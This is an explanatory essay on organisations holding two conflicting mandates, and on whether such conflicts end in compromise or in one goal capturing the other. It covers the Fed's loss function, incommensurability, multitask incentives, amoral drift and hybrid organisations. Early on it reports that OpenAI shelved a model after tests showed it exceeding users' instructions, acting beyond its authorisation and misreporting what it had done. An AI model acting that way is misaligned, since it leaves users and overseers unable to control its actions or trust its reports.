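# Organisations with two conflicting mandates: compromise, or capture of one goal by the other

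## What a dual mandate is and how a conflict between its goals can end

A dual mandate is a charge to pursue two goals that can require opposite decisions. It may come from a law, a charter or the purpose of an organisation's founders. The United States Federal Reserve, for example, has to promote employment and keep prices stable. Microfinance banks have to lend to the poor and make a profit. Some American agencies have had to both promote and police an industry, and the companies that build the most powerful AI systems promise to do so safely while they depend on income from selling them. Some people who study organisations expect a lasting compromise between the two goals, while others expect one goal to take over the other.

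OpenAI faced such a conflict, between revenue and safety, in September 2026, and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The commercial case for release was strong because observers expected a major improvement on the previous model, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). But in tests the model went beyond users' instructions and did not accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that Jain described high levels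 of deception.

### Logics and hybrids

Disputes of this kind are usually about more than one launch date, because the people on each side have learned to judge success differently. Sociologists call a shared set of values, rules and measures of success an institutional logic. Markets, professions and charities each have one. For example, staff at a nonprofit hospice may put the family first, while investors in a for-profit hospice want a return whether or not the family comes first. Roger Friedland and Robert Alford gave the idea its classic form in 1991, when they named five core institutions that each have their own logic: the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, families, democracy and religion (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2014). Patricia Thornton, who developed the idea with William Ocasio, added that once a logic becomes dominant, executives look at the problems and solutions that fit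 it and overlook the rest.

A hybrid organisation builds two such logics into its core work. *Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) cites a study of the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, where the musicians saw the orchestra as an artistic body and the administrators saw it as an economic one. The two groups never resolved this difference, and it led to conflict when they negotiated salaries.

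An organisation can have a dual mandate without being a hybrid. The Federal Reserve is a useful contrast to hybrids because similar kinds of economists work on both of its goals, using the same models.

### What a central bank has that most organisations lack

Unemployment and inflation conflict. A central bank that cuts interest rates to create jobs may push prices up. Economists handle this with a loss function, a formula that adds up how far the economy has missed each goal:

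L = (inflation gap)² + w(unemployment gap)²

Each gap is the difference between the actual figure and the desired one, and the best policy is the one that makes L smallest. Yellen (2012) used a function of this type in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy*, a speech she gave as vice chair of the Federal Reserve. In the text that ForexLive (2012) reprinted, the function represents the social cost of missing the two goals. The notes ForexLive published with the speech specify desired inflation of 2 per cent, desired unemployment of 5½ per cent, equal weights, and a further term to discourage abrupt changes in interest rates.

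The weight w sets how much excess unemployment counts relative to excess inflation. If w is 1 and unemployment is 9 per cent, the unemployment gap is 3.5 points and its square is 12.25. Inflation of 5.5 per cent with no unemployment gap gives the same loss. In a speech published by the Chicago Fed (2014), the same conversion for September 2011, when unemployment was 9 per cent, also gives 5.5 per cent. If w were 4, one point of excess unemployment would count as much as two points of excess inflation.

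Squaring the misses also favours compromise. Doubling a miss quadruples its penalty, so a policy that misses both goals by a little usually has a lower total penalty than one that hits the first and badly misses the second.

Economists disagree about w. *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (Debortoli, Kim and colleagues, 2019) finds that the weight on economic activity should be high, sometimes higher than the weight on inflation. The Federal Reserve has had its dual mandate since 1977, and in 2012 it promised only a "balanced approach" to the two goals, which is vaguer than the formula (*Designing a simple loss mandate for the Fed*). Still, the disagreement is over a number, and anyone who proposes a number can work out what it implies.

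Company law creates a dual mandate in the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both take this form. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, also requires the directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision and reach a result that some person of sound judgement could approve. Shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, but the public that is supposed to benefit cannot. The form therefore protects directors who give up profit for the public benefit, but does little to force them to do so.

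### Conflicting goals and incommensurable goals

Two goals conflict when an organisation cannot fully achieve both. They are incommensurable when there is also no agreed rate at which a gain on one makes up for a loss on the other. Unemployment and inflation conflict, but a committee that adopts a weight w has made them commensurable for its own purposes. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) points to an old precedent for this. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but hinted that a stipulated currency might do well enough in practice.

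Philosophers have a test for the stronger claim that no rate exists at all. Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. Perhaps they are equally good? Then a slightly improved legal career, with a somewhat higher salary, say, ought to beat the clarinet. To most people it does not. Chang named this the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, sets out its steps:

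1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B were not equally good either, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The same test can be applied to a company deciding whether to release a risky product. Suppose its directors can't say whether releasing it is better or worse than waiting, and then the revenue forecast for the release rises by a million dollars. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra million should make releasing better, but hardly anyone would think it does. Safety and profit therefore seem incommensurable by this test.

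The result is less solid than it looks, because the same pattern has other possible explanations. One is that nobody knows how much harm the product would do, and a million dollars is small compared with that uncertainty. Another is vagueness, which the philosopher John Broome thinks accounts for the supposed cases of incommensurability. "Safe enough" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that releasing is better. Chang thinks the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which would mean they can still be compared.

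Boards can also fail the test for a reason that does not apply to Raz's lone musician. Suppose one director would accept a risk for $1 billion and another only for $5 billion. They would disagree at $2 billion, and adding $1 million would not change that. The small improvement doesn't settle the choice for the board, just as it doesn't for the clarinettist, even though each director has an exact rate in mind. For much of what companies call safety, this kind of disagreement seems likelier than the absence of any rate. Engineers and governments routinely weigh safety measures against cost, and anyone who rejects a more expensive precaution has put some limit on what the extra safety is worth. Chang reports the objection that such sums cannot accurately measure the value of a life. That may be right, perhaps especially for harms too large for anyone to make good. But whether no rate exists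 or an organisation's people cannot agree on one, nobody can prove from its accounts that it gave up too much safety.

### Choosing without a rate

Even then, the stronger party does not necessarily win. Boot (2017) points out that Raz, who thought incommensurability was pervasive, still held that it leaves room for a rationally justified choice. There are at least three ways to make such a choice.

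An organisation can adopt a fixed priority, so that any gain in safety outranks any gain in revenue. Such a rule is nearly impossible to follow, because a company that took it literally would never release anything. Chang gives the case of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor can do this without misjudging the value of a life, because a tolerable life requires a balance.

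A minimum threshold is more practical. The organisation must meet a set standard of safety before it may pursue revenue. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model with what it classes as "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This approach does not require a rate of exchange between safety and revenue, but somebody has to judge what is sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. How firmly the threshold holds depends on the people who can change it.

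The remaining way is to judge case by case. Under the economist Amartya Sen's version of the rule, the chosen option need only be no worse than the alternatives, so either of two incommensurable options will do. The weakness is that a series of choices can plainly be a mistake even though each one is permissible. Raz's musician could switch to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and so on. A company could lower its release standards in the same way, one defensible exception at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that an earlier choice has consequences for later ones, and that a person who departs from it should openly disown it. This gives organisations a reason to keep written precedents.

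Even so, a series of loose judgements could favour either goal. For decisions to favour the same goal regularly, something such as money, hiring or the choice of what to measure has to push them that way each time.

### Five ways a conflict can end

| Outcome | What happens | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Each goal gives up something in the same decision, and both keep real force. | A product comes out late and with limits that cost sales, but with some risks that the safety staff wanted to remove. |
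| Alternation | The organisation attends first to one goal and then to the other. | Budgets, hiring and targets swing one way and later swing back. |
| Separation | Different units or different organisations take one goal each. | Each side has its own head, staff and money, and disputes move to the border between them. |
| Capture | One goal regularly decides whenever the two conflict, while the other survives in words or paperwork. | The weaker goal never imposes a serious cost, and its public wording shifts to fit the stronger one. |
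| Breakdown | The conflict stops the organisation working or ends the arrangement. | Deadlock, mass departures, a split, a sale or closure. |

Nonprofit Quarterly notes that scholars commonly picture institutional change as one dominant logic replacing another, with any coexistence temporary. Smith and Besharov likewise expect strong hybrids to end in demise or in mission drift, the gradual movement of an organisation's actions away from its stated purpose. But the organisation they studied, Digital Divide Data, followed a different course. Founded in 2001, it hired disadvantaged people in Cambodia to do data entry and helped them move on to better jobs. Until 2004 its leaders concentrated on reaching the most disadvantaged. From 2005 to 2008 they concentrated on building a sustainable business, and in 2009 and 2010 they turned back to expanding the social work. An observer in 2007 could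 reasonably have concluded that the business goal had captured the organisation, because only the later return to social work made it look like alternation instead.

Putting the two goals in separate units can also hide capture. Universities set up patent offices and hospitals set up doctors' practices partly to keep commerce away from the core mission. But if the commercial unit brings in all the money and the other unit can only write reports, the commercial goal has captured the organisation despite the separation.

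The clearest sign of capture is that one goal consistently loses when pursuing it would require a large sacrifice of the other. A safety department that gets its way only when its proposals cost little money has been captured, however often that happens. Changes to a mission statement are weaker evidence, since organisations also make them for honest reasons, but they count for more when decisions that required a large sacrifice have favoured the same goal. Capture can also favour the mission over money, as when a charity's managers treat the budget as a formality until the funds run out.

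Organisations as different as a Bolivian bank and an AI company can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: what each goal required, who decided between them, which goal gave way and what was lost as a result, and whether that goal later recovered.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, the first answer is clear enough. On the second, OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision on safety advice to the company's leadership, who are also responsible for bringing in revenue. On the third, OpenAI put safety ahead of revenue, but it is hard to judge how much revenue it gave up. IANS notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, so it still had a new model to sell. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so some of the commercial reasons supported the same decision as the safety reasons. The pauses in training earlier in the year are somewhat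 better evidence that safety could hold back the business. OpenAI says it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It says it held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. The fourth answer depends on what OpenAI released afterwards and whether it had to lower its safety standards to do so.

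## Why one goal might be expected to take over

The usual argument for expecting capture runs as follows:

1. When two goals have no agreed rate of exchange, the people who decide between them have discretion.
2. They tend to use it for the goal that others can measure, that brings them pay, or that the organisation needs in order to survive.
3. Measurement, pay and survival usually favour the same goal.
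4. That goal therefore wins most of the conflicts, and the other survives mainly in words.

On this argument, a manager can care about both goals, decide every case in good faith and still end up serving only one of them. The argument fails if any of its steps is false, and the weakest is probably the claim that the pressures all favour the same goal.

### Discretion and the single objective

The financial economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that nobody can maximise two things at once. Suppose the owners of a firm tell its manager to maximise both profit and market share. Cutting prices may raise both for a while, but eventually a further cut increases market share but reduces profit, and the owners' instruction doesn't settle whether to make it. The manager can then defend almost any decision, so the owners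 can't hold the manager to account. Jensen concluded that a firm needs a single objective, and proposed its long-run market value.

Jensen's mathematics is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Owners can weight the two goals, as a central bank does, or tell the manager to maximise profit while meeting a minimum standard for the other goal. Both instructions are definite, and neither treats the second goal merely as a means to profit.

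Economists also disagree about whether market value is the right objective. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that many companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that shareholders want only money. The economist Milton Friedman thought that companies should make profits and leave individuals to support good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this for charitable giving, but argue that it fails when the same act produces both the profit and the harm. For example, Walmart's shareholders could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. Hart and Zingales concede that a board could pass off self-interest as ethics, and that market value may be the best objective available if shareholders' moral views differ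 enough.

Jensen's argument supports the claim that a dual mandate gives managers discretion, but it does not show that they will use it to favour profit. Jensen worried that managers would use it to serve themselves, and some managers would use it to favour the mission.

### How measurement and pay tilt effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went beyond drilling and gave students answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

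In the model, an employee divides effort between two tasks. Call them revenue work and safety work, and call the effort on each t1 and t2. The employer can measure revenue work, with some error, but cannot measure safety work at all. The employee receives a fixed wage plus a1 for each unit of measured revenue work. The pay rate that is best for the employer and employee taken together is:

a1 = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r × s1² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

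- B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more revenue work and a little more safety work.
- C is the personal cost of effort to the employee. C11 is the rate at which an extra unit of revenue work becomes more costly as the employee does more of it, and C22 is the same for safety work.
- C12 is the amount by which more work on one task raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the employee's time and attention.
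- r is the employee's dislike of risk, and s1² is the variance of the error in measuring revenue work.

The numerator is the value of extra revenue work minus the value of the safety work it displaces. For each extra unit of revenue work, the employee does C12/C22 fewer units of safety work. The denominator reflects risk, because a bonus based on a noisy measure makes pay depend partly on luck, and employees who dislike this need compensation for it.

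A made-up example gives a sense of the sizes. Let the cost of effort be

C = ½(t1 − 1)² + ½(t2 − 1)² + ½(t1 − 1)(t2 − 1)

and let B1, B2, r and s1² all equal 1. The cost is lowest when t1 and t2 are both 1, so this employee will put one unit of effort into each task for a flat wage, perhaps out of professional pride. From the cost function, C11 and C22 are 1 and C12 is 0.5. The top of the fraction is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the bottom is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and the best pay rate is about 0.29.

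The employee increases revenue work until the added burden of one more unit equals the pay for it, and adjusts safety work until one more unit adds no burden. This gives t1 = 1 + 4a1/3 for revenue work and t2 = 1 − 2a1/3 for safety work.

| Pay rate for revenue work | Revenue effort | Safety effort | Value of the work, less the costs of effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
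| 0.29 (the best rate) | 1.38 | 0.81 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 1.50 |

A rate of 1 pays the employee the full value of the revenue work. It would be the right rate if revenue were the only task and the employer could measure it perfectly. Here it cuts safety effort by two-thirds and leaves the employer and employee worse off than with no bonus. If safety work were worth twice as much as revenue work, the best rate would be zero.

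Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employee who doesn't mind how their hours are split between two tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all of the employee's effort to it. They use this to explain why home improvement contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder with such a bonus might skimp on courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the rival explanation that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline clause would lapse.

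This supports the argument for capture less than it may seem to, because an employer who values both goals should reward the measured one only weakly, and some do. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their outlets and typically paid those outlets' managers no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Franchisees, who owned the other outlets, kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties. On this reading, the chains avoided bonuses because bonuses would have tempted managers to neglect the outlet's long-term value.

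Work on one task may also make the other easier. If the same tests find both faults that annoy customers and faults that endanger them, C12 could be negative, and a bonus for revenue work would then increase safety work too.

Measurement leads to capture only if the person who sets pay undervalues the unmeasured goal or lacks control over what staff gain from the measured one. Company shares can remove that control, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the Harvard Law Review, treats staff paid in shares as a source of pressure for profit at AI companies.

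### Public agencies

Most civil servants have no bonus to work for, but Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that a similar bias appears in American government because Congress and the president reward and punish whole agencies. They can change an agency's budget or powers, or call its head to a hostile hearing. Agencies will therefore do too much for goals that are easy to measure, and too little for goals that are hard to measure and get in the way of the others. In Biber's theory, this can happen without lazy officials, and without capture in the usual political science sense of an industry controlling its regulator.

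An agency could protect a neglected goal by learning to measure it, but Biber gives several reasons why many don't. Some goals, such as scenic beauty, depend too much on taste to measure. Others cost too much to track. In the mid-1980s, a researcher estimated that fully tracking yearly changes in the population of one major bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Agencies also often pay less than private employers, so they attract people with a particular mission and recruit from professions trained to carry it out. Once these people run the agency, they have little reason to develop measures for anything else.

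The United States Forest Service is Biber's main case. Congress set it up around 1900 to protect water supplies and produce timber. A 1960 law added recreation, grazing and wildlife to its goals, and a 1976 law required it to maintain a diversity of plants and animals and to protect soil and scenery. But the Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened species such as the spotted owl, the Service was slow to gather information about those species. In a 1990 survey, its own employees said that it concentrated heavily on timber.

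This fits the theory but does not show that measurement was the cause. The congressional committees that controlled the Service's money wanted more logging in the 1980s, and so did President Reagan. The Service may have been doing what its funders wanted, rather than favouring the goal that was easiest to measure. Either way, two new laws did not give the other goals equal force.

### Owners who share the mission and sell it anyway

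A company's mission can fail even if every shareholder supports it. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift and use a hostile takeover bid to explain it.

Suppose a company has a million shares. It would be worth $100 a share with a clean process and $150 a share with a dirty one, but the dirty process would do $60 of damage to other people for every share. In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders who feel responsible for a decision count their part of the damage against it. A shareholder who values a dollar of damage to others at more than five-sixths of a dollar of their own money votes for the clean process. If all the shareholders gave the damage full weight, the dirty company would be worth only $90 a share to them, and they would unanimously vote against it.

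Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share, however many people sell. The bidder also announces that if they win a majority, they will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A shareholder who refuses has a share worth $100 if the bid fails and receives $110 if it succeeds. A shareholder who sells gets $120 either way, which is $20 more if the bid fails and $10 more if it succeeds.

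A shareholder has a moral reason to refuse only if their own sale decides whether the bid succeeds, and Hart and Zingales call the chance of that negligible. If the chance is one in 10,000, the $60 of damage counts for only 0.6 cents in the decision, against a gain of at least $10. The chance would have to be greater than one in six for the moral reason to outweigh even a $10 gain. So every shareholder sells, and the bidder makes $30 a share from a change that all of them would have voted down.

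The process doesn't work in reverse. A buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 a share for stock that would be worth $100 after the cleanup. In the model, people feel responsible for harm they choose to cause but not for harm they fail to prevent, so nobody has a reason to accept the $50 loss.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption about conscience. Hart and Zingales admit that harmful bids of this kind would fail if shareholders refused to do what they could not wish everyone to do. Legal changes have also made such bids much harder in the United States. In Delaware a bidder can rarely, if ever, force out the remaining shareholders at a price far below the original offer. Many companies also have a poison pill, a defence that in effect obliges a bidder to win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders can vote against a bid they dislike.

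Hart and Zingales think a weaker drift may persist because many directors and fund managers mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. But *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of steps that may reduce a company's market value. The pull towards profit is therefore strongest where shareholders act individually and weaker where they vote.

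Competition can force a company to choose between its clean process and its survival. Suppose a clean product costs $8 to make, a dirty one costs $6, and both sell for $10. Choosing the clean process gives up $2 of profit on each unit. If the price falls to $7, the dirty firm earns $1 a unit and the clean firm has to close. Hart and Zingales point out that shareholders may then be more willing to vote for the clean choice, since it costs them only $1 a unit. But managers and workers who want the company to survive may prefer the dirty process. A clean company with a single dirty rival has a further excuse for switching, because losing the whole market to that rival may do more total damage than staying in business and using the dirty process itself. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would do anyway.

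### Support from outside and changes at the top

An organisation can also give up part of its mission in exchange for political support. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes such a bargain at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. Private power companies opposed the Authority, and it needed local support. It ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.

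Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to ward off a threat and the outsiders gain influence over what it does. The Authority's agricultural staff came to defend the colleges' interests. They opposed the valley work of the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped poor farmers. They also fought the Authority's early policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use and conservation, and the Authority later bought much less land.

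The Authority's need to survive shaped these choices, as the argument for capture predicts. But it gave way on conservation to satisfy the people whose support it needed, rather than to raise its own income or pursue a goal that was easier to measure. Its electricity programme benefited from that support.

Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio looked for a similar shift across a whole industry. Their 1999 article, *Institutional Logics and the Historical Contingency of Power in Organizations*, covers American higher education publishers from 1958 to 1990. From interviews and the industry's history, they identified an editorial logic, under which publishers saw their work as a profession and valued editors' relationships with authors. In the 1970s a market logic displaced it, and publishing became a business in which executives watched their competitors and expanded their firms by buying others.

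To test whether this changed who held power, Thornton and Ocasio used event-history models to estimate how each feature of a firm affected the chance that its top executive would be replaced in a given period. The firm's size and structure determined succession under the editorial logic, while competition in the product market and the buying and selling of companies determined it under the market logic. Thornton's summary of a companion study describes a similar change in takeovers. Publishers that relied on networks of relationships to produce and distribute their books ran a higher risk of acquisition in the market period, but not in the editorial period.

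These findings suggest how one logic could replace another without anyone being persuaded. Executives who still worked by the old rules could lose their jobs, or their firms could lose their independence, and the people who replaced them would notice different problems. But both studies compare an earlier period with a later one, and much else in American business changed over those years. Changes in management also don't prove that the books got worse. In other industries, a displaced logic has often survived at the margins and occasionally revived.

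### Pressures that favour different goals

The argument for capture is most convincing when measurement, pay and survival all favour the same goal, but often they don't. A charity may depend on donors who pay for its mission. An agency that attracts staff with a cause rather than a high salary gives them a reason to defend that cause. A company's managers may fear a fatal accident more than a poor quarter, and they can easily count accidents after they happen.

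The goal that takes over need not be financial. Biber cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson on the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which for many years concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug distribution and other organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug cases carried a greater risk of corruption and scandal.

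A goal seems most likely to lose out to the other when neglecting it causes harm that arrives late, falls on outsiders and is hard to trace to any one decision. Customers then won't pay for it, managers can't measure it, and the organisation can survive for years without it. Many environmental goals and some kinds of safety fit that description. A goal is much less likely to lose out if customers notice at once when it is neglected.

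### Drift without capture

An organisation can also move away from its original purpose because the world has changed. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define mission drift as a perception among outsiders that an organisation's actions no longer fit its image. They argue that outsiders judge separately whether the organisation is still authentic, meaning true to its principles, and whether it is responding to changes around it. A change can therefore seem responsive but inauthentic. Netflix moved from distributing other companies' films and programmes to making its own, and it prospered. Blockbuster, a chain of video shops, stayed closer to its old business and did not offer online DVD rental until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

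Grimes and colleagues also think an organisation is most likely to keep to its core business when it has roughly enough money. They expect one with few resources to shift its goals to suit its funders, and one with a large surplus to drift from its mission because its leaders can afford pet projects. The article bases these proposals on earlier research and examples, and does not test them.

Drift in this sense is a matter of perception, so outsiders can miss it or see it where there is none. Organisations may widen the wording of a mission until it covers whatever they now do. They may also set up a visible programme for the neglected goal while the main business carries on as before. Grimes and colleagues give the example of large oil and gas companies that give alternative energy far more prominence in their advertising than in their investments.

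Critics of the theory object that it treats a mission as a single purpose. This matters when an organisation has two mandates, because supporters of one goal can see any move towards the other as drift. A safety-minded company that starts selling more products may have given up on safety, or it may be raising money to pay for safety work. Observers can tell which only from what the company chooses when the two goals conflict.

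## How two goals might be kept alive together

Many organisations pursue conflicting goals for decades without deciding which matters more. Richard Cyert and James March explained how in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a founding work on organisational decision-making. They saw a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and have to keep renegotiating. The members usually reach only a "quasi-resolution" of their conflicts, which lets work continue while the disagreement remains. Gaba and Joseph (2023), in *Content and process*, quote Cyert and March's remark that the procedures for handling conflict "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". On this view, a firm can work without the single objective that Jensen thought it needed.

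### A factory with two targets

In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien recount Cyert and March's example of a firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers. Smooth production means long runs of a standard product, but some customers want custom orders, which require staff to stop and reset the machines.

Suppose the factory runs for 40 hours a week and receives one custom order on each of its five working days. Resetting the machines for custom work and back takes four hours, however many orders staff make in between. If staff make each order on the day it arrives, they lose 20 hours a week to resetting. If they refuse custom work, they keep all 40 hours but lose those customers.

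Cyert and March described three habits that let a firm live with such a problem. First, the firm splits the problem between departments, so that the production manager worries about lost hours and the sales manager about late orders. Second, each department accepts a good enough result instead of seeking the best possible one. Production might accept losing two hours a week on average, and sales a wait of three weeks. Third, managers attend to the goals in turn. They run standard goods until the waiting orders become a problem, make all those orders together, and then return to standard goods.

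| Staff switch to custom work | Hours lost per week | Longest wait before the switch | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 20 | 1 day | Sales only |
| Every week | 4 | 1 week | Sales only |
| Every two weeks | 2 | 2 weeks | Both |
| Every three weeks | 1.3 | 3 weeks | Both |
| Every four weeks | 1 | 4 weeks | Production only |

Switching every two or three weeks satisfies both departments, and nobody has to decide how many hours of production a day's delay is worth.

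If customers start to insist on delivery within a week, no timetable meets both targets. The firm then needs slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep running in the short term. A spare machine for custom orders, for example, would stop the two departments from competing for the same hours. According to Gaba and Joseph, slack usually builds up when a firm does well, and Cyert and March thought that this happened unintentionally. When slack runs out, managers face the choice between the two goals that it had let them avoid, so a bad year tests a dual mandate better than a good one does.

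Organisations that attend to goals in turn don't necessarily give them equal turns. Gaba and Joseph report that managers tend to respond to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when the higher-priority goal is going well. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 2008 study by Greve, which suggests that insurers turn to growth once they have met their profit goals. At a struggling firm, the lower-priority goal might never get its turn, unless neglecting it threatens the firm's survival, as poor safety can at an airline. Gaba and Joseph add that this research assumes a stable and agreed order of priority, and does not explain what happens when meeting one goal means failing at the other. A company that turns to safety only after selling a dangerous product can't undo the injuries, so taking turns suits it less well than it suits the factory, which can make a late order next week.

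Splitting the problem also has a drawback, because people come to see only their own part of it. At Motorola, head office and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity, while an established division saw it as a threat. The conflict ended when the company separated the units, which could then compete for customers without fighting over each decision.

### Where to expect the most conflict

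Some pairs of goals need much less managing than others. In *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations* (2014), Marya Besharov and Wendy Smith argued that the level of conflict depends on centrality and compatibility. Centrality is the extent to which both logics shape the organisation's core work, rather than one staying at the margins. Compatibility is the extent to which the two logics call for consistent actions. Combining high and low levels of each gives four types of organisation.

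| Type | Logics in the core work | Compatibility | Predicted conflict | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | Both | Low | Extensive | A data-entry business that hires disadvantaged people |
| Estranged | Mainly one | Low | Moderate | An oil company with a small renewable-energy programme |
| Aligned | Both | High | Minimal | A coffee company that cuts out middlemen to benefit farmers |
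| Dominant | Mainly one | High | None | A health insurer that runs a public health campaign |

*A Framework for Exploring the Degree of Hybridity in Entrepreneurship*, by Shepherd, Williams and Zhao, describes a real coffee company and a real insurer. Va Va Coffee set out in 2009 to shorten the chain between Kenyan growers and their customers, which could leave more money for both the growers and the company. Humana, the insurer, aimed to make the communities it served 20 per cent healthier by 2020. Healthier customers make fewer claims, so the campaign hardly competes with the main business.

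Compatibility can change, however. Once Va Va Coffee has cut out the middlemen, any further rise in the price it pays farmers has to come from customers or its own margin, and the goals begin to conflict. An organisation can also be free of conflict without being balanced. The dominant type has no conflict because its core work already follows one logic.

The contested type, to which Digital Divide Data belongs, is the hardest to sustain.

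### Taking whole practices from each side

About 1,100 French companies employ long-term unemployed people for up to two years and sell what they produce. Sales bring in about 80 per cent of the companies' income on average, and the state pays a subsidy because the recruits are less productive and need more supervision. Pache and Santos (2010), in *Inside the hybrid organization*, compared four of these companies that had expanded across the country. Two recycled waste and two supplied temporary workers. In each pair, a social organisation had founded or helped to found one company, and the other had grown out of a large multinational.

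From 62 interviews and company documents, Pache and Santos identified ten practices on which the social and commercial sides disagreed, such as legal form, branding and the use of volunteers. In 30 of the 40 cases (four companies with ten practices each), the company used a practice intact from one side or the other. Pache and Santos called this selective coupling in the version they published in 2013, which ESSEC Knowledge's *Multiple Logics, One Goal?* summarises. In the other 10 cases, the company either compromised or adopted a practice on paper and did something else, which sociologists call decoupling. Earlier researchers had expected companies in this position to compromise or decouple on each practice.

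The recycling company Socycle (a pseudonym) let its local sites run themselves and sent the profits of its commercial sites to nonprofit owners, in line with its social goal. It also imposed a national brand and monitored the sites centrally, in line with its commercial goal. It decoupled one practice by adopting standard procedures that the sites did not follow.

Pache and Santos suggest that pretence is hard to keep up with partners who deal with a company for years. A blend takes effort to invent and may leave both sides dissatisfied, but a partner who gets its way completely on some practices has a reason to stay. The arrangements were also stable, as about 80 per cent of the practices the companies used in 2007 dated from the early stage of their expansion.

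The two temporary work companies combined practices in an unexpected way:

| Practice | Temporg, founded by a social group | Work&Co, founded by a multinational |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | For-profit | For-profit |
| Local sites | Branches of one company | Separate legal entities |
| Brand | One national brand | No common brand |
| Central monitoring | Yes | No |
| Volunteers | None | Managers from the parent company volunteered to run sites |
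| Professional bodies | Joined the social and commercial ones | Joined the social and commercial ones |

The multinational's offshoot looked more like a charity than Temporg did, although Temporg had charitable founders. The offshoot's leaders told Pache and Santos that people in the social sector suspected them of only wanting money, so they used what they called a "chameleon tactic" and worked through respected local partners. Temporg's founders already had the sector's trust and could freely adopt business practices. The recycling pair followed the same pattern. Visible signs of a mission may therefore be better evidence of whose trust a company needs than of how much its leaders care.

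Selective coupling has only a limited bearing on dual mandates, because the French state had largely settled the conflict over goals. Everyone Pache and Santos interviewed agreed that the purpose was to get unemployed people back into work. A company needed state accreditation to operate, and the national employment agency decided whom it could hire under the scheme. The companies were therefore choosing how to pursue a goal that the state enforced. An organisation without such a regulator could combine practices just as well and still let one goal decide everything important.

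### Fixed limits and flexible meanings

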